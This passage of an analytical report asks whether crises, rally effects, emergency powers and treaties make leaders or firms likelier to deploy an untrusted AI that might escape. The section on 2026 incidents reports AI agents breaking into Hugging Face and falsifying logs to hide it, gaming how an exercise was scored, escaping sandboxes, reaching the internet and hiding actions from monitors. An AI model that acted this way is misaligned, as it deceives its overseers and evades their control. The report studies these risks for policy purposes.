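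### What distressed companies do

Evidence from companies close to bankruptcy is mixed. Assaf Eisdorfer (2008) examined 40 years of data on American firms. Healthy firms usually invest less when markets are volatile, because they may learn by waiting whether a project is worthwhile. Eisdorfer found that distressed firms invested more at such times, and that these investments created less value. We would expect this if shareholders hoped to keep any winnings and leave the losses to lenders.

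Erik Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies took less risk as they got closer to financial distress. They shifted spending away from exploring for new fields, where many wells turn out to be dry, and toward drilling in fields they already knew. Gilje also found this pattern when debt levels changed in ways the companies had not chosen, which makes it less likely that bad managers were causing both the debt and the drilling decisions.

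Eisdorfer measured how much firms invested in turbulent periods, while Gilje measured how risky their mix of projects was. Both findings could be true of the same firm if it spent more in a volatile year but chose safer projects. Lenders probably also account for part of the difference. Gilje found the clearest drop in risk among companies with bank loans or debts due soon, and a company that must renew a loan in six months has a strong reason to avoid risks that would worry its bank.

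American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, show what can happen when lenders have little fear of losses. Many of the associations were insolvent by the early 1980s. The federal government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money, and regulators let many of the associations stay open. Many invested the deposits in speculative property. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

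### Leaders who face prison or death

A company director can look for another job after a bankruptcy, and he is more likely to find one if he avoided reckless gambles near the end. A dictator who expects to be shot if he loses power has no such reason to be careful. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans compared leaders across most of the twentieth century. They found that leaders in danger of losing office by force were more likely to start conflicts, while those in danger of losing it by ordinary means, such as an election, were less likely to. Evidence about firms' caution under threat therefore applies better to leaders who may be voted out than to those who may be overthrown.

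Gilje's finding about lenders may also apply to governments that depend on a foreign patron for weapons, money or chips. Like a lender, the patron can cut off a government that acts recklessly. But a global shock leaves patrons with less to give, and once the help has stopped, the threat to withdraw it no longer restrains the government.

A safe way out makes a cornered leader behave more like the company director. Bashar al-Assad had one in December 2024, when he flew to Moscow as rebels closed in on Damascus. Muammar Gaddafi stayed in Libya in 2011, and rebels killed him. If exile is worth half as much to a leader as his office, he gains only half as much by winning, so his cut-off for the loss from an AI's escape also halves. A ruined leader's cut-off of 1 would fall to 0.5.

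A global shock can also remove the option of exile. The United Arab Emirates took in Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, when Kabul fell in 2021. In March 2026, Iran was attacking the Emirates with missiles and drones.

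## Rallying behind leaders

A leader with nowhere to flee may still survive if his own people decide to keep him. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% within about two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A leader who gets a rally like this has less need for a desperate gamble, so a shock that rallied people behind many leaders at once might prevent many gambles. But most rallies are far smaller than Bush's, and some leaders get none.

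### From crisis to approval

The political scientist John Mueller described the effect in 1970, after studying about 300 polls on American presidents between 1945 and 1969. Presidents tended to lose support over time, but sudden, dramatic international events that directly involved them interrupted the decline. Bad news had about the same effect as good news. For example, John F. Kennedy's approval rose in 1961 after the failure of the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which he had backed.

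Early researchers thought people rallied behind leaders out of patriotism. Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro later suggested another explanation, which Murray (2017) describes in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*. When a crisis begins, the president knows more about it than anyone else. Opposition leaders who attack him may soon look foolish, so they keep quiet or offer vague support. Reporters mostly cover arguments between politicians, so the news becomes less critical. Voters hear few complaints, and more of them say the president is doing well. If the opposition keeps attacking him, his approval may not rise at all. Murray concludes that both explanations are partly right, since patriotism helps start the biggest rallies and the return of criticism helps end them.

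Higher approval then has to make the leader more likely to stay in office. Suppose a prime minister expects to win 45% of the vote in a two-party election next month, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points. He has about an 11% chance of winning, which a rally worth 3.5 points would raise to 35%. Suppose an untrusted AI could help him rig the vote, giving him a 40% chance of survival with or without the rally, but has a 20% chance of escaping. Under the enlistment inequality, the rally cuts the highest cost of an escape that he would accept from about 1.5 to about 0.25. But a prime minister who expected only 35% of the vote would have almost no chance of winning even with the rally, so it would barely change the cost he would accept.

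### Most rallies are small

Those 3.5 points are a realistic figure for the United States. In *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?*, Baker and Oneal (2001) measured how presidential approval changed after all 193 of the country's militarised disputes between 1933 and 1992, meaning cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The average rally after a use of force was too small to distinguish from chance. According to Murray, disputes during a crisis, but not during an ongoing war, added about 3.5 points, and a president could expect at most 5. Rallies were more likely when the White House spoke publicly about the dispute and both parties supported its policy.

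Full-scale wars were the exception. They consistently produced large rallies, but made up only 2% of the cases, or about four wars. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, similarly found that only the Second World War, the Gulf War and the Iraq War clearly raised a president's net approval (approval minus disapproval) by 10 points or more.

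Leaders in other countries have even less reason to expect a rally. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2024) uses surveys that were under way when disputes broke out to compare people questioned before and after. Across 34,118 responses covering 46 disputes in 27 countries, the disputes on average reduced support for the national leader.

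These averages may understate how much a global shock can rally voters behind a leader. Most militarised disputes are minor, and few voters will change their minds about a president because of a naval stand-off they barely noticed. A shock severe enough to make leaders desperate is more like a war or the September 11 attacks. But such a shock also harms voters more, which gives them a reason to turn against the government.

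### Who got a rally

Spring 2020 is the best test, because the pandemic reached most countries within weeks and few voters thought their own leader had caused it. In the first four months of the year, approval of 11 heads of government tended to rise with the number of cases in their countries. The table compares some leaders from that spring with leaders in later crises. The pollsters asked different questions, so the size of each change matters more than the level of approval.

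| Leader and crisis | What pollsters measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volodymyr Zelensky, Russian invasion, 2022 | Trust | 37% | 90% |
| Scott Morrison, Australia, pandemic, 2020 | Satisfaction | 41% | 68% |
| Donald Trump, pandemic, 2020 | Approval | 44% | 49% |
| Joe Biden, Russian invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Approval | about 41.5% | about 41.5% |
| Donald Trump, Iran war, 2026 | Approval | 41% | 39% |

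Before these crises, Zelensky had lost much of the popularity that won him the presidency in 2019, and many Australians were angry with Morrison for taking a holiday in Hawaii during the bushfires. The political scientist Michael Colaresi argued that voters are less likely to rally behind a leader who is losing popularity, caught in a scandal or close to an election, because they suspect such a leader of creating the crisis for his own benefit. The support for Zelensky and Morrison need not contradict this argument, since nobody could suspect Morrison of creating the virus and few Ukrainians thought Zelensky had invited the invasion.

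Political rivals helped too. Morrison brought the leaders of Australia's states, some of them from the opposition party, into a national cabinet. In Ukraine, Zelensky's predecessor Petro Poroshenko supported the country's defence, although prosecutors had accused him of treason two months before the invasion.

Political unity doesn't always help the leader. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israelis supported the war, and Benny Gantz, an opposition leader, joined an emergency government within days. But about 80% of Israelis told pollsters that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, should accept responsibility for failing to prevent the attack, and Gantz got much of the credit for unity. In a poll in the first week, Netanyahu's party, Likud, fell to 19 seats in parliament from the 32 it had won in 2022, though some of that loss came before the attack. Gantz's party would have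 won the most seats.

### The war without an American rally

Trump's attack on Iran in February 2026 suggests that full-scale wars don't reliably bring leaders a large rally. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed American polls from the first two months of the war and found no rally. Support for the war approached 50% in some early polls, then fell. Trump's approval rating slipped from 41% just before the attack to 39% by 7 April, and in mid-August it was still five points below its pre-war level.

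Most of the opposition came before fuel prices rose, so prices are not the main explanation. In a CNN poll from the war's first two days, about 60% disapproved of the decision to attack, and the same share said Trump had no clear plan. Only 27% thought the United States had tried hard enough to negotiate. Trump had chosen this war, so he could not present himself as a victim the way Bush could in 2001.

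The parties also disagreed about the war from the start. FBC News' *Trump approval steady at record low amid Iran conflict, survey finds* (2026) reports that 77% of Republicans supported it in March, while about four in five Democrats did not. Andrew Payne of Chatham House, a British research institute, quoted in the Miami Herald, thinks polarisation increasingly limits rallies behind a president to his own party. Most of its members already approve of him, so he has little support to gain there.

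The cost to households then made matters worse. Petrol prices rose by about 50%, and by the spring, when the fighting had cooled, 63% of Americans said the increase had hurt their finances, according to Air Force Times. The Express Tribune's *Trump's approval hits new 36% low as fuel prices surge* (2026) reports that Trump's approval rating fell from 40% to 36% in one week in March. It was 32% in mid-November, after his party lost control of Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Trump approval holds near career low at 32%, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026).

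People who support a war may not support the leader waging it. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) describes a November survey in which 45% of Americans approved of the year's military actions against Iran. In another poll that month, only 26% approved of Trump's handling of Iran.

People can still rally behind a leader during hardship. Ukraine's economy shrank by more than a quarter in 2022, and its people blamed Russia. But voters may punish a leader for rising prices even when the cause lies abroad. Biden did not start the war in Ukraine, but RealClearPolling's *How Trump’s Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* shows his approval falling to 36.8% in the summer of 2022, when inflation reached 9%.

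Inflation after the pandemic was worldwide, but the *Financial Times* found that every governing party in a developed country that faced a national election in 2024 lost vote share. This weakens the idea that a leader hurt by a worldwide crisis has a ready excuse. A global shock can protect leaders in its first months and still bring them down later.

### What polls in Iran can show

Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026) notes that some observers attribute the Iranian government's survival to a rally in which even its opponents united against the attack. Street gatherings seem to support this explanation. In September, state-affiliated media celebrated 200 consecutive days of pro-government demonstrations. Ynetnews' *'Won't leave until Zionist regime destroyed'* describes broadcasts of the gatherings as part of a campaign to project unity,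 but also says many participants are genuine supporters.

Crowds don't show what people who stayed at home think, and polls may not either. Suppose 20% of Iranians support the government, and 40% of the rest say they do because they are afraid of the caller. Measured support would be 52%. If the war frightened more people and 60% of the rest claimed to support the government, measured support would rise to 68% even though nobody had changed their mind.

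Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people how many names on a list they support, without asking which ones. Half the sample sees a list that includes the leader, and the other half sees the same list without him. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who support him. Timothy Frye and colleagues tried this in Russia in early 2015, after the annexation of Crimea, and found that Vladimir Putin's support was within about ten percentage points of the figure in ordinary polls. Rallies in autocracies can therefore be real, but we can infer little about Iran under bombardment from one result in Russia.

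The NPR article *Up to one-fifth of Iranians still support hardline rulers despite war* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) reports an estimate that suggests the government's base is small. But one-fifth of Iran's 92 million people is about 18 million, which may be enough to staff the security forces and fill public squares. Without comparable figures from before the war, we can't tell whether the base grew.

The Iranian government's survival doesn't prove that people rallied behind it. Dagres and Ostovar (2026) recall in *The Iranian People in the Aftermath of Repression and War* that security forces had massacred protesters over two days in January, before the war began. People who hate a government may stay at home because they fear its police, or because bombs are falling. This can protect the government from an uprising for a while, but it reassures leaders less than popularity would.

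### The rally runs out

Samuel Kernell, an early critic of Mueller, assumed that a rally fades to nothing over five months, according to notes on his *Explaining Presidential Popularity*. Some disappear faster. Trump's approval rose five points in March 2020 but lost that gain by June, when it was 39%. By 2022, disputes over vaccines, masks and school closures had left little unity, and Parakilas (2022) argued in *COVID-19 Put the Lie to the Idea of a Unifying National Tragedy* that the pandemic had deepened existing divisions. Zelensky's rally lasted much longer, but trust in him fell from 90% in May 2022 to 52% in December 2024.

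A leader who knows that rallies fade will not feel much safer during one if the threat to his position is further off. George H. W. Bush had an approval rating of 89% after the Gulf War in early 1991 and lost the next election 20 months later. If he had been desperate, the rally would have removed any reason to gamble that month, but he would still have had reason to worry about the election.

An expected fall in popularity can even bring a gamble forward. Suppose a president wants to put an untrusted AI in charge of his air defences, and his parliament would approve it this month but not in the autumn. If he thinks he may need the AI by the winter, he has to act while he is still popular, even though waiting would give his engineers more time to test it.

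A rally can also make retreat harder. In Argentina, police broke up a large protest against General Galtieri's government on 30 March 1982. Three days later, crowds gathered in the same square to cheer the seizure of the Falklands. Galtieri then had to choose between fighting Britain and giving the islands back, which might have turned the crowds against him again. He fought, and the rally ended when Argentina surrendered about ten weeks after the seizure.

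Leaders can sometimes gain support by ending a crisis instead. *Rally 'round the flag effect*, an encyclopedia article, describes research finding that American presidents from 1953 to 2016 gained about three points when an international crisis ended. That gain might make it easier for an elected leader to accept a modest peace, but it would hardly help a leader who expects to go to prison after a defeat.

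### Popular at home, losing at the front

A rally may not weaken a leader's motive to gamble, and may even strengthen it, when the main threat he faces is a foreign army. In Ukraine, 90% trust in Zelensky did not stop the Russian attack. Unity helped the army at first because many people volunteered, but by April 2024 Ukraine was so short of soldiers that it lowered the conscription age from 27 to 25.

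Suppose a president keeps power only if he avoids both a military defeat and a revolt at home. He has a 20% chance of avoiding defeat. Using an untrusted AI would raise that to 40%, after accounting for the 20% chance that it escapes.

| | Chance of avoiding a revolt | Survival without the AI | Survival with the AI | Highest cost of escape he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rally | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
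| During the rally | 90% | 18% | 36% | 0.9 |

The rally makes the president safer but also more willing to gamble, because winning the war is worth more to him if he will still be in office afterwards. This result depends on treating defeat and revolt as separate dangers. If a defeat would cause the revolt, popularity today adds little to his chances of staying in office either way.

A rally discourages a gamble only when it removes the danger that the AI was supposed to remove. It can make an AI unnecessary for rigging an election or watching the opposition, but not for directing missiles.

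### When critics fall silent

When critics stay silent, they help to produce a rally, but they also leave fewer people who might stop a reckless decision. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible. Barbara Lee was the only member of either house to vote against it. She warned that the wording was too broad, and received so many death threats that she needed police protection. Later presidents relied on the same authorisation for two decades of operations, in countries that few members probably had in mind when they voted.

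Murray describes research suggesting that politicians and journalists avoided criticising Bush after the attacks because they expected a public backlash. In 2004, more than a year into the Iraq war, *The New York Times* admitted that some of its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 invasion had not been rigorous enough.

Ukraine's use of Clearview AI shows how quickly a government under attack can adopt a disputed system. The American company identifies faces by comparing them with billions of photos taken from the internet. Italy's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in March 2022 for breaking data protection law. That month, less than three weeks after Russia's invasion, Ukraine's defence ministry began using the software, which Clearview had offered for free. Privacy campaigners abroad warned that it might misidentify people at checkpoints. Ukraine had good reasons to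 accept the offer, and face recognition, unlike some AI, has no aims of its own. But a government could accept an untrusted AI just as quickly if its domestic critics felt objecting would help the enemy.

A rally can therefore weaken both a leader's motive to gamble and the restraints on doing so. Suppose that in calm times one leader in five wants to gamble and opponents stop three-quarters of them, so 5% of leaders go ahead. If a rally halves the number who want to gamble, but opponents now stop only half of them, 5% still go ahead. Formal emergency powers could weaken the restraints further.

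In the United States in 2026, by contrast, Trump got no rally, so his opponents had little reason to keep quiet. At the start of the war, 62% of Americans told CNN that he should need congressional approval for further military action, and by November 71% wanted Congress to pass a law ending the conflict. An unpopular war may make a president more desperate, but it also makes it easier for his critics to refuse him new weapons or powers.

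In Iran, critics fell silent, but there was no clear sign that people had rallied behind their leaders. People can stop opposing their rulers out of fear as well as unity, and if fear is the reason, the rulers still have a motive to gamble.

### Popular leaders and desperate ones

Rallies most help elected leaders who face a vote soon and whose country has suffered something they did not cause. Such leaders might cheat to win an election, but few would use an AI they thought might escape just to avoid a comfortable retirement. The leaders most likely to gamble are those who expect prison or death if they lose power, and they usually fear generals, rebels or a foreign army more than voters. Popularity gives them some protection, since soldiers may hesitate to overthrow a well-liked leader. But people are most likely to blame a leader who is losing a war he started.

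Zelensky was a partial exception in the first days of Russia's invasion. He might well have died if Kyiv had fallen, and he had one of the largest rallies in public support ever recorded. But the danger came from Russia, and foreign weapons and his own army did more to reduce it than his popularity did.

People can rally behind armed groups too. The Palestinian pollster Khalil Shikaki found that support for Hamas in the West Bank rose from 12% in September 2023 to 44% around the end of November. In Gaza, where Israel was bombing and Hamas's survival was at stake, it rose only from 38% to 42%. A failing AI company can expect even less, because its lenders want their money back whether or not the public sympathises with it.

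## Emergency oversight and emergency powers

Popularity often doesn't remove a leader's wish to gamble, so it matters whether anyone else can stop him. A crisis can lead to treaties, inspectors or emergency shutdown rules that make this possible. But it can also give a government emergency powers to override companies and courts that would have refused it.

### Three crises that produced rules

Several well-known international safety agreements date from the months after a disaster or a near miss.

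| Crisis | Agreement | Time taken | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, June 1963 | 8 months | Any limit on weapons |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial ban on nuclear tests, August 1963 | 9 months | Underground tests |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping after them, September 1986 | 5 months | Any duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons |
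| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Action plan of the G20, a group of large economies, November 2008 | 2 months | Legally binding rules |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | G20 approval of stricter capital rules for banks, November 2010 | 26 months | Quick effect (banks had until 2019 to comply fully) |

Most of these agreements dealt with a problem the crisis had exposed, though not necessarily with its cause. For example, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours in October 1962 to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters, so the two governments set up a direct line. Negotiators also had earlier work to build on. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl, and bank supervisors had been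 meeting in Basel since the 1970s. The governments that signed had also come through the worst of the crisis and were able to make concessions.

A desperate leader can't wait for diplomats to negotiate a new agreement. The fastest binding agreement in the table took five months, while engineers might get an open-weight model running in one month. An agreement can therefore stop the leader only if an earlier crisis led to it and the leader's government has signed it. France and China refused to sign the test ban, and China exploded its first bomb 14 months after other countries signed it.

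Agreements are also weaker when they rely on governments to report on themselves. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A 1986 convention now requires governments to report such accidents, but a government that fears the consequences may still try to hide them.

These three cases are famous partly because they ended in agreement. After Covid-19 emerged, members of the World Health Organization took more than five years, until May 2025, to adopt an agreement on future pandemics.

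### AI companies stop their own training

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, concluded that the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercise would be scored. The attack did not involve a desperate actor, since the agents belonged to one of the world's richest AI companies and nobody had ordered them to attack.

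OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and the company said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

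Each company decided when to pause and when to resume. No other company had to pause with it, and no government had promised to. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, which a company with plenty of investors can easily survive. The struggling laboratory described earlier, which spends $50 million a month, would spend about $18 million over 11 idle days. If it had three months of cash left, that would be an eighth of it. The companies most tempted to gamble are therefore the least likely to pause voluntarily.

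The pause produced some evidence on how hard these models are to contain. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

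In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses, which they reported in October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a company with so many skilled engineers has this much trouble containing its own models, a besieged government running a copied model would probably do worse. That would make p higher in the enlistment inequality, whatever the leader believes it to be.

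### The White House accord and the channel to Beijing

On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

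An outside auditor might notice if one of the six ran short of money and began cutting corners. But a company that already expects bankruptcy loses little by dismissing its auditor, because the accord carries no legal penalty. The accord doesn't cover the Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models. It also concerns how companies run themselves, so it leaves governments free to do what they like with a model.

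An executive order that Trump signed in June has the same gap. The order is meant to give the government more knowledge of new models before their release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. That knowledge could help officials stop a careless company, but it could also help a desperate government find a model worth taking.

The United States took longer to reach an agreement with China. American officials travelled to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI escaping human control, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. They returned to the idea of an emergency channel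 in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September they agreed to set one up and to hold further talks by November.

Those talks took place at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite promise in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

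The channel apparently hasn't opened. A week before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and specify who would be at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The countries would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

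A working channel could help prevent a war that would leave one of the two governments desperate. If stray American agents broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But the channel would only carry information, so neither country could use it to stop the other from using an AI. It also leaves out the smaller states that are more likely to face ruin.

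The promise about human involvement has a loophole, at least as Bessent described it. A president who is losing a war could order a counterattack himself, let an untrusted AI choose every target, and still claim to have kept the promise because a human launched the operation.

On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in overseas data centres, as CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports. Unlike the accord or the channel, this control takes computing power away from someone who wants it, and the United States could apply it to any government that rents American chips abroad. But the department was trying to close a loophole in its export controls, and competition with China was probably a bigger reason than the summer's accidents.

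### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the US government was asking AI companies for more caution, the Pentagon was trying to remove limits that one of them had set. It wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused.

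The United States attacked Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The dispute began before the war, so the war didn't cause it, though the formal decision came in the war's first week.

The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It had officially called Claude a risk. This is weak evidence about reckless enlistment, because the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order, not that it might seize power. But it suggests that an army finds it hard to give up a useful system in the middle of a war, even when it is nowhere near defeat.

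Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to order other agencies and contractors to cut ties with Anthropic.

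But Hegseth had also relied on a second law, and on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld his decision under that law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges accepted as reasonable the fear that such a refusal during fighting could lead to deaths. They did not require evidence that Anthropic meant harm.

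The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires before excluding a supplier. The court treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government might now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

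Anthropic has so far kept its limits, and the Pentagon told MeriTalk after the ruling that it had stopped using the company's products. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

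A desperate government would gain nothing by excluding a supplier whose model it needed. It might buy from a competitor instead, so one company's refusal is a weak restraint when that company has several capable rivals. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. If five companies sold models good enough for the job, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only 33%.

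The government could also order the company to hand over a copy of Claude, since the model runs partly on rented computers inside the country. Removing the model's refusals would take some engineering, and Anthropic's staff might resign or work slowly, but a government with a few skilled engineers of its own could probably do it without them, given time. It could avoid this work by starting with an open-weight model, which no provider can withdraw.

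Courts can overrule a government, but they may be too slow to stop a gamble. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in late March, about three weeks after Hegseth's decision, while the designation under the other law stayed in force. Her final ruling took nearly six months. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized American steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court forced him to give them back on 2 June, eight weeks later. The mills were undamaged, but a court can't recall an AI that has already copied itself onto other people's computers.

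### Whether it matters what caused the shock

People tend to restrict a technology after it hurts them and to relax the restrictions when they badly need it. In November 1973, with oil scarce a month into the Arab embargo, Congress approved a pipeline across Alaska and barred most of the environmental lawsuits that had delayed it for years. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil from that pipeline along the Alaskan coast, and in 1990 Congress passed a law that required new tankers to have double hulls.

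If AI follows the same pattern, shocks caused by AI should tighten oversight, and other shocks should loosen it. The events of 2026 fit the first prediction fairly well. Mythos revived the talks with China and led the White House to take more interest in testing, and the accord followed the attack on Hugging Face.

In mid-November, outages disrupted American banks, national security systems and more than 18,000 flights. Cybersecurity experts thought the likely cause was companies' rush to patch flaws found with AI, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). But the top American intelligence official said the outages were unconnected and came from maintenance and technical changes. Trump replaced his cyber director that week and announced the guardrails with Xi a day later, although he had long argued that regulation would help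 China win the AI race. The outages may have helped change his mind, but the two governments had been planning to talk about AI since September.

The second half of the claim has less support. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before the war with Iran, and Trump signed his June order on new models while that war was still unresolved. Ukraine's adoption of Clearview's face recognition and the Israeli army's reported reliance on Lavender are better examples of wars loosening limits. Wars can also tighten limits that apply to the enemy, as with the ban on selling advanced chips to Russia after 2022.

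An AI disaster can discourage even leaders who are not bound by any rule, by changing what they believe. The ruined leader from the enlistment inequality, with s = 0.10, q = 0.30 and p = 0.20, will accept any cost of escape below 1. He thinks the AI has an 80% chance of staying under control, so his overall survival chance of 30% implies a 37.5% chance if it does. If the news from Hugging Face persuades him that the AI has a 40% chance of escaping, his overall chance of survival with it falls to 22.5%, and the limit on the cost he will accept falls from 1 to about 0.3.

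The same news may also convince him that a controlled AI would be more powerful than he had thought, which would raise his cut-off again. To bring it back to 1, he would have to believe that such an AI gave him an 83% chance of survival. An accident could therefore make him more cautious or more eager, depending on whether it frightens or impresses him more.

It probably also matters whose AI did the damage. A government that loses control of its own model learns to distrust it, but one whose power stations are failing under attack by an enemy's AI may conclude that only another AI can defend them in time. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, the Soviet Union similarly concluded that it needed nuclear weapons of its own.

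The Pentagon has shown a mild form of this reaction. In May its technology chief, Emil Michael, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because the model was especially good at finding and patching software weaknesses. The Pentagon had blacklisted the model's maker two months earlier. An AI-caused shock thus seems most likely to strengthen oversight when it is an accident and no enemy is about to exploit the same technology.

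### Cutting off the chips

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes that governments prepare emergency measures before an AI escapes. An escaped system still needs data centres, networks and electricity, so the authorities could contain it by cutting these off. If the problem were an accident, such as trading systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers could interrupt them, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. An AI deliberately resisting control would adapt to such measures, so officials would need a planned series of harsher ones.

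The measures depend on how serious the incident is. In the least serious cases, operators isolate a single system. In more serious ones, governments shut down parts of the network and cut off the AI's access to computing power. In an extreme emergency, governments shut off electricity and accept catastrophic damage to their own societies to prevent something worse. They then have to remove the AI before restoring service, because it might have hidden dormant copies on other machines.

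These measures could work well against a failing company. Its data centres use a public electricity supply, its managers can go to prison, and the police don't answer to it. A militia would be harder to reach, because it may hold territory the government doesn't control. A desperate government would be harder still, since its own officials operate the switches. They can remove an automatic circuit breaker before turning the AI on, and would have good reason to if they feared the breaker might stop their missiles during a battle.

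Shutdown plans could even make the gamble more tempting. Gruetzemacher argues that they might deter an AI from trying to take over, which would lower p. But a leader who expects other countries to contain an escaped AI may also worry less about causing an escape. Suppose he would gamble only if he put the harm from an escape below 1, and he puts it at 1.2. If he reads that Washington can shut down a rogue AI within a day and lowers his estimate to 0.8, he will gamble. Such plans are still worth having, since somebody may lose control of an AI by accident, but governments should avoid promising more than they can deliver.

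Other proposals would give outsiders some control in advance. Belfield suggested a treaty under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Inspectors would visit large data centres and check a register of chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run. The treaty might be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three capable suppliers, while each dual-use nuclear good covered by export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

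Belfield expected these institutions to take years or decades to build. They would also do more to prevent secret training than to stop someone from running a finished model. Such rules commonly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a standard estimate, training Moonshot's original Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold.

### Ways around the controls

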